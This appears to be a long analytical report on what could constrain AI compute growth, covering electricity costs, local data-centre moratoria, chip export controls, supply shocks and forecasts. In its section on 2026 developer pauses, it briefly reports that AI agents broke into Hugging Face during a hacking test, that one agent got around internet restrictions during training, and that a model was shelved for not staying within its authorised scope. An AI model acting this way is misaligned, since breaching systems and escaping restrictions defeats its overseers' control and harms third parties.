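Feng and You also attributed $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 to data centres, which paid $3.12 billion of it, or 38%. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion of that year's costs but were billed more than $16 billion. The data centres' shortfall could explain less than half of that difference, so other users must also have paid less than they cost the grid.

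### When large users lower rates

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year, or $50 per megawatt-hour. Data centres then buy another 5 million megawatt-hours a year. The average fixed cost falls to $44 if serving them adds $100 million to fixed costs, but rises to $56 if it adds $400 million.

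E3, a consultancy, reports that Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand but the smallest increases in rates. Rates rose most in California and New York, even though demand there fell. This shows that growing demand doesn't always raise rates, but it is weak evidence that data centres lower them, because states differ in many other ways. California, for example, has spent heavily to protect its power lines from wildfires. Fortune (2026) reports that residential electricity prices in Virginia rose more than 13% in the year to mid-2026.

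In a working paper, researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or about 4% of the total increase, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month. The researchers found no clear increase from data centres owned by the largest technology companies, but did find one from centres that rent space to other firms.

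Past effects on household bills were therefore probably small on average, though larger in some regions. Future effects could be much bigger. Zhou and colleagues modelled 371 announced projects in Texas, which would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which adds $16.40 for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours used. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. But many announced projects never open. If only a quarter of the capacity opens, the modelled increase in wholesale prices is about 40% smaller.

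Bills could also rise if utilities build for data centres that never open, because their other customers would have to cover the fixed costs.

### Making data centres pay

Some states now require data centres to supply their own power. Delaware was the first, in August 2026, according to Arshad. Kantra reports that six states have recently set special terms for very large electricity users. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades they need.

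Zhou and colleagues' results support building power plants close to data centres. When their model allows new gas plants at data centre sites, the price increase for households falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. But if data centres stop contributing to shared transmission costs, the increase in the main case grows to 1.87 cents. A rule requiring data centres to bring their own power therefore works best if they also keep paying for the grid.

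The advocacy group Food & Water Watch argues that it isn't enough for data centres to pay for their own grid upgrades. New power plants elsewhere may also need grid upgrades, and the plants' owners recover that cost through higher wholesale prices.

These rules are unlikely to make large AI projects unaffordable, because power plants cost much less than data centres, but the turbine shortage could delay the projects.

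### Other grievances and moratoria

Nearly 90% of existing data centres are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones would be in rural areas, according to NPR Illinois' *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026). In a survey the article describes, rural residents worried most about electricity costs, followed by the loss of farmland and overuse of water.

Communities also object to noise and air pollution. Memphis residents had already fought over xAI's gas turbines. A data centre can also cause pollution far away. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* reports that fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the power used by 403 large sites, and people downwind of the power plants that burn them may breathe the pollutants.

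Tax breaks also cause anger. Kantra reports that the Cornell researchers estimate each dollar of state incentives brought workers $180 of income in California but only $2 in Virginia.

Many local governments have responded with moratoria, which usually stop officials from accepting new applications. Estimates of their number vary widely. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026) cites an incomplete tracker that lists 76 localities that had attempted or passed a moratorium or ban. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned construction, but that count may include restrictions milder than a moratorium.

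At the state level, New York ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, Texas paused permits and grid connections, and Pennsylvania and Oregon introduced their own restrictions.

Local governments don't always have the power to impose a moratorium. Hood County, Texas, rejected one after a state senator said the county lacked the authority and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Critics also question whether the 25-megawatt limits have a clear technical basis, and developers could raise the same objection in court.

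### Does opposition slow total growth?

Opposition could stop projects, delay them or move them elsewhere. Only stopping or delaying them reduces total computing power, and a cancelled project reduces it only if the developer would otherwise have built it and doesn't build a replacement.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of US data center investment cancelled after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a smaller estimate for that quarter from the firm Relae, which counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, and developers withdrew the other five.

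At Epoch's estimate of $24 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 11 GW. If the announced sums cover only the buildings and their power equipment, at about $9 billion per gigawatt, they would pay for about 29 GW. Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But the total could also overstate the computing power lost. Opponents most often stop projects at an early stage, when many still lack financing or a grid connection and might have failed anyway.

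**Delayed projects.** SemiAnalysis compared local restrictions with records of individual projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). In October, SemiAnalysis found 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoria but expected delays to only three projects. These total 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW it expected to open in the US in 2027. Many of the other projects already had permits, lay outside the restricted area or wouldn't need approval until after the moratorium ended.

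The 2.3 GW figure is probably too low because it excludes the freeze on environmental permits in Texas. SemiAnalysis also sells the forecast it was defending. In November it cut its forecast of spending on AI chips, partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing mattered more than the midterms, according to 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026), so opposition was not the main reason for the cut.

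Even a loss of this size would delay growth only briefly. If the power needed for new chips grows 1.8x a year, a one-time loss of 6% delays growth by a little over a month, and a loss of 15% by about three months. To lower the growth rate itself, opponents would have to block a growing share of new capacity each year.

**Relocated projects.** None of these trackers counts how much capacity moves elsewhere, so the net loss is unknown. *AI數據中心泡沫破裂？* (莊, 2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, developers pull out early from areas with strong resistance and look for friendlier ones or for former industrial land. Some projects barely have to move. SpaceX, for example, plans a data centre on land that Brownsville, Texas, removed from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply there.

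Moving a data center project becomes harder as more places impose restrictions, because the new site also needs power. Owners of sites with all their approvals may then charge higher rents, which would make computing more expensive even if total capacity kept growing.

The evidence suggests that local opposition has moved or delayed projects more than it has slowed total growth. Projects due in 2028 or later are more exposed because many still need permits. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) identifies Texas and Georgia as high-risk states. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis has said a strict statewide moratorium would worry the firm if it also blocked sites that generate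 their own power, because developers could not then avoid it by staying off the grid.

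## Export controls, supply shocks and deliberate limits

Local opposition can stop a data centre, but national politics can affect chips everywhere. A government can restrict who gets chips, a war or trade dispute can interrupt their supply, and developers can decide to build or train less. These affect compute differently. Chips that one country can't buy may go to another, a factory without power makes fewer chips, and a developer that halts a training run still has all its chips.

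### US controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. In October 2022 it released controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and a year later it tightened them to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reported. The rules for Chinese buyers now depend on the chip and on where they use it:

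- **Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips:** BIS used to presume that it would refuse sales to China. Since January 2026 it has judged applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must certify that the US has enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).
- **More powerful chips**, such as Blackwell, did not get this easier treatment.
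- **Chinese-owned companies abroad** need a licence wherever they operate, which BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026).
- **Rented chips** outside China were generally legal for Chinese customers until November 2026.

BIS then restricted renting too. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they have reason to know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s, which draw only about a megawatt. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over linked sites, and those already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Legal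 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says about 40 other countries were already covered.

ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute abroad. For training frontier models, which requires large clusters, the share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule blocks sets China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to block roughly half of the rented compute to cause a delay of six months, the figure in the article's title.

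The rule may stop less, because Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States and systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Most of the known rented capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where the operator of the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could escape the rule.

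Enforcement is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* reports that the Commerce Department had resisted the restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that President Trump defends sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing". He also helped Jensen Huang, who opposes strict controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, a few days after the rule took effect. But ChinaTalk cites a report that TSMC and Samsung have already begun pausing shipments to some Chinese customers.

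### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents in total, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

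Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists its capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents, the power of its computing equipment as 170 MW and its cost as $6.4 billion. The data centre needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for Colossus 2. China can build power plants quickly, so it can tolerate inefficient chips better than most countries, but it still has to make enough chips.

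Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei that year and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes a gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

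Imports could change this far more quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls because three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ByteDance and Alibaba have applied to put 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asian data centres, according to ChinaTalk, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

### Whether controls reduce the world's total

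As long as chip factories are the bottleneck, export controls mostly redistribute compute. If China can't buy a chip, Nvidia can sell it to someone else. The US requirement to certify sufficient domestic supply reflects the same competition for a limited number of chips.

Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may even increase total AI compute, because a gigabyte used by Nvidia instead of Huawei currently yields almost three times as much. Letting Chinese chipmakers buy EUV machines would add little compute in the short term, because ASML already can't meet demand and would have to take the machines from other customers.

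Export controls could reduce total AI compute in two ways. First, controls on older chipmaking equipment, which is less scarce than EUV machines, stop Chinese factories from making chips that nobody else would make instead. Second, if electricity becomes the bottleneck in the US, chips diverted from a finished data centre in Malaysia to an American site could sit unused until that site gets power.

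Export controls affect who has compute far more than how much exists, because the capacity that could be lost is small compared with growth. If controls eliminated 10% of one year's new capacity, equal to China's whole share, instead of moving it elsewhere, the world would make up the loss in about six weeks. This assumes that new capacity grows 2.5x a year.

### Dependence on Taiwan

An interruption to production in Taiwan would be much more serious, because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips and does most of the packaging there. No other manufacturer could replace more than a small part of that output for years.

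If new capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year, the industry will add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 81 million in 2027. Losing 90% of the 2027 additions would leave 8 million, and the world's cumulative total would grow by about 15% that year instead of 150%. Existing chips would keep working, but deliveries of new ones would stop after about two months, since TSMC packages chips roughly eight weeks before they ship.

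This is the largest shock that any constraint on compute could cause, but its probability is very hard to estimate. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US, which gives Beijing an economic reason to avoid one.

### Critical minerals and tariffs

China has answered chip controls with limits on mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors and military equipment. China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and broadened them that October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that these restrictions helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural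 graphite.

China suspended its mineral export ban for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. But Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing requirements and the ban on exports for US military use remain. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the US goes ahead with its new rule on rented chips, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Reviving the mineral ban is an obvious option. That would hurt American factories first, but most AI chips come from Taiwan and most of their memory from South Korea. Controls that still applied to the minerals once they reached other countries' factories would be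 a greater danger to AI compute.

Tariffs make computing more expensive without stopping its supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it. This raises server prices by 12% and adds $172 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW US data centre, about as much as a three-month delay would cost. At Epoch's cost estimates, a buyer with a fixed budget would get about 7% less computing capacity.

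On 25 November, the US announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. The rate on Taiwanese servers and any exemptions for chips matter more for AI than the rate on Chinese goods.

### The 2026 war in Iran

The war that began at the end of February 2026 tested how well chip production copes with a supply shock. It largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months:

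- **Electricity for chip factories:** the closure cut off 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. But TSMC spent less than 3% of its revenue on electricity in 2024, so prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.
- **Helium:** chipmakers use it to cool wafers, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Gulf. One source puts the semiconductor industry's share of consumption at 24%. The remaining supply could therefore cover its needs almost three times over, if it outbid other users and could arrange delivery.
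- **Data centres outside the Gulf:** higher energy prices could kill some planned projects in Europe and Asia. US gas prices stayed stable because export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more American gas.
- **Data centres in the Gulf:** Iran struck two American companies' data centres and threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with an eventual goal of 5 GW. Epoch doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.
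- **Investment:** Gulf funds put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. Losing that money would hurt some developers, but the largest technology companies spend far more.

Epoch concluded that even a long closure probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute. The economist of AI who did the analysis described his research on energy and helium as quick, so it is useful to check the conclusion against later events.

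Samsung and SK hynix had enough helium to last at least until June but paid premiums for American supplies (Fortune, 2026). By August, helium prices had doubled and the disruption had spread to bromine and sulphuric acid (Manara Magazine, 2026). SK hynix's profits still rose in the third quarter, as did shipments of Google's TPUs. Epoch's forecast for chip production has held up well so far.

The war may have a more lasting effect on where companies build. In one scenario from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a long war delays construction in the United Arab Emirates by a year and raises building and insurance costs. The value of a data centre there then falls from first among ten countries to sixth, 7.8% below that of one in the US. The World Economic Forum (2026) likewise expects investors to favour safer countries. That would shift compute to other regions, but each region investors avoid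 also leaves fewer sites with available power.

The risk has not disappeared. In November, Trump was still discussing energy shipments through Hormuz with Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What developers paused in 2026

Several developers slowed their own work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI described the delays that followed in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced delays of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

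| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | From late September, until it had more safeguards |
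| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

The late-September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that it followed an incident in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

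None of these measures cancelled chips or data centres. Halting a run cuts the training time used to calculate its compute, but the developer still has the same number of chips and can use them for other work. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, a two-week delay leaves them about 6% smaller at any given date than they would have been. The biggest buyers' spending plans for 2026 barely changed between July and October.

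A long pause could eventually slow data center construction. Developers that can't release better models may earn less than they promised to pay suppliers such as Oracle, which would then have less reason to build. A pause of a few weeks would be too short to have this effect.

### Proposals to slow down, and the case against them

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title resembles that of an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither commitment limits how many chips a company buys.

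Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A rival could also use the chips and electricity that a cautious company gave up, leaving total compute unchanged.

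Trump rejects a slowdown. He said in September that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's decision to delay a model. Delaying a model can address a known fault in it, but doesn't address Amodei's concern about the pace of the whole industry.

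On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and those terms do not cap training runs, chip purchases or data centres.

The US and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited by NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't describe them. A limit on compute would go much further than these promises, because it would require both governments to check each other's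 chips and data centres.

The main change in federal policy on compute since the November elections has been tighter control of chips for China, not a limit on American developers. Trump's party lost seats, but he has two years left in office. Unless he changes his mind, Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto of a law that forces developers to slow down.

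## Which limit binds first

A training run needs chips, power, data, money and permits at once, so the scarcest of these limits its size. To combine the limits in one forecast, researchers have to express them in the same unit and for the same date.

### Epoch's calculation for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four technical limits would allow by 2030. It left open whether anyone would pay for a run that large. Each midpoint in the table is halfway between the ends of its range on a logarithmic scale.

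| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Midpoint | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | One developer can use 2 to 45 GW across many US sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | One run can use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ | Batches grow with the cube root of model size |

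Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power binding first and chips second. This estimate is close to the lowest limit because a run has to satisfy all four. The latency wall is so high that it hardly affects the estimate.

When the limits are uncertain, the lowest one tends to fall below even the lowest of their median estimates. For example, if power and chips each have a 50% chance of allowing a training run of a given size, and the two are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both allow it.

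To estimate roughly how much this matters, we can treat Epoch's ranges as 80% intervals of independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The lowest of the four limits then has a median of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the midpoint of 2 × 10²⁹ for power. The chance that all four limits allow 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about a third.

In reality the limits are related. Epoch's model uses a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data-centre power and the growth of chip production, because heavy investment in chips usually comes with investment in power. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the chance would rise only to about 40%. This rough calculation suggests Epoch was somewhat optimistic about its own ranges, although its full model used curves of a different shape.

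However, Epoch was too cautious about power. It assumed supply would grow only as fast as utilities and analysts expected, which left roughly 30 GW for US AI data centres in 2030. By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW, probably including around 20 GW in the US.

### Why the named bottleneck keeps changing

In 2023 and 2024, most analysts thought advanced packaging was limiting the supply of AI chips. Epoch then named power as the main limit for 2030. By the end of 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint, and in 2026 N3 wafers also ran short. Europe 2031 now expects a shortage of EUV machines to slow growth the most through 2031.

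Some of these claims are compatible because they concern different dates. Epoch's 2024 study described packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the current constraints on chips, and named power as the limit for 2030. It also mentioned a possible wafer shortage. Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, though Epoch thought Nvidia might one day outbid such customers. But AI chips then needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, so Epoch left a wafer shortage out of its main forecast.

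Bottlenecks also change because companies respond to them. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and the shortage moved elsewhere. One shortage can hide another. If factories can't make enough chips, data centres need less power, so the N3 shortage of 2026 makes it hard to tell whether the grid could have supplied more.

In the same rough calculation from Epoch's ranges, unlimited power would raise the median of the lowest limit from about 10²⁹ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Training runs growing 5x a year would cover that fourfold increase in less than a year. Even if a forecast is right about the first bottleneck, it can therefore be badly wrong about how long growth will last, because that also depends on the next one.

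### How much of the world's compute one run can use

Even without a shortage of any particular part, the largest training run can't outgrow the installed stock of chips forever. Suppose a run uses 5% of the stock and grows 5x a year, while the stock grows 2.5x. The run's share then doubles every year:

share after n years = 5% × (5 ÷ 2.5)ⁿ

A frontier run's share reaches 100% after about 4.3 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, puts that share at about 2.5% in 2025. Starting from that figure adds one year to the time needed to reach 100%.

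This calculation assumes that runs don't get longer. While runs are still getting longer, the computing power a run uses at once grows only about 2.9x a year. The stock grows 2.5x a year, so a run's share of it rises by 17% a year. That share would start doubling each year only when developers stop lengthening their runs, which Epoch expects around 2027.

The largest run's growth would slow well before it used every chip. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have 33% of AI data-centre power and use 80% of that for its largest run, or 26% of the total. If the largest run's share starts at 5% and doubles each year, it reaches 26% in 2.4 years. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the total stock of chips.

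The 80% looks too high. Epoch derived it by assuming that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute grows 4x a year, serving those models takes a quarter as much as training the new one, which leaves 80% for training. But *AI in 2030* reports that inference has been taking 60% to 80% of compute. If a company had a third of the stock and used half of its share for inference, it could give one run at most 17% of the total, and would reach that limit in about 1.7 years. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year and supply only 3x to 4x, so companies have good reason to keep many chips for inference.

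### The leading developers' share

Josh You's May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to everything the leading developers do with their chips, including experiments and inference. He estimated that five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since given more precise estimates:

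| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The central estimates total 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the 12 million to 16 million in service. The rest run recommendation systems, open models, smaller developers' work and much else.

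OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If all five developers kept up that pace while the world's stock of AI chips tripled each year, they would be using all of it sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This is only an illustration, because Epoch has good growth figures only for OpenAI, and other users would pay to keep some of their chips. But it shows that the leading developers' computing power can't keep growing faster than the world's stock for much longer.

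After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing each year only if the whole industry did the same. You calculates that spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending would have to grow about 2.9x annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2029. You thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop without that speedup, because even flat spending would keep adding chips.

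### Where the forecasts disagree

The main forecasts measure different things:

| Forecast | Quantity | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest feasible training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Power, then chips |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Largest training run on current trends | 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Growth continues if investment does |
| Dean, 2025 | Leading company's compute | 3.4x a year until the end of 2027 | The stock grows 2.25x and the company's share 1.5x |
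| *Slowdown After 2028* | Largest training system | 3.55x a year, then 1.4x from about 2028 | Budgets stop growing |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading developers' compute | Outgrows the world's total for a few more years | They run out of chips to take from others |
| Europe 2031 | World's AI capacity in gigawatts | About 370 GW by 2031, with growth falling to 1.25x a year | EUV machines |

Some of the apparent conflicts disappear when we convert the forecasts to the same quantity. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. At 1.4x growth a year, the largest run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch's *AI in 2030* gives the same figure, although Epoch is known for predicting continued growth and Nesov for predicting a slowdown.

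Growth in training compute could slow a lot and still reach these forecasts. *AI in 2030* describes its forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of its day, but that is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, growth of 2.6x a year would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, and 3x a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹. Meeting either forecast therefore wouldn't prove that growth had continued at 5x a year.

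Europe 2031's slower growth doesn't rule out such runs either. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, 370 GW would power roughly a billion H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of that total.

Forecasts of electricity demand can also be wrong even when forecasts of computing power are close. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch's later estimate of 20 million. But he expected them to need only 15 GW, about half the actual figure.

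The main disagreement is about whether money will limit growth around 2030. Epoch's *AI in 2030* argues that if developers' revenue keeps growing about 3x a year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 and justify the spending at each stage. Nesov also thinks growth depends on revenue, but he considers the necessary revenue less likely than Epoch does.

Toby Ord is pessimistic about how much reinforcement learning improves a model with each additional FLOP, which doesn't contradict any of these forecasts of how much compute there will be. Where the forecasts agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent, because Dean and Nesov both use Epoch's trends for hardware improvement.

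### What slower growth would do to AI capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

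Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent's time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency).
2. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments.
3. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This implies that each percentage increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by a constant percentage.

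Together, these steps make the growth rate of time horizons proportional to the growth rate of compute for research and training. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, time horizons that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship holds, compute growth of 2.5x a year would double the time horizon every nine months or so, and growth of 1.4x would double it about every two years.

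Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models gained somewhat less than the slope predicted, possibly in part because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

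When the model is applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

If returns to compute are falling, as results for the largest models may suggest, the delays are even longer. In the projection that assumes falling returns, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

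These forecasts depend heavily on assuming that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, AI systems doing research could not speed up their own improvement without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues counted human researchers as a separate input, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers alone make little difference. But Whitfill's work with Wu on whether labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

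The assumption about algorithms matters most if compute stops growing altogether. In this model, growth in time horizons would gradually fall towards zero. In estimates where algorithms keep improving at half their usual speed or faster, progress would continue at a fifth to three-fifths of its usual pace.

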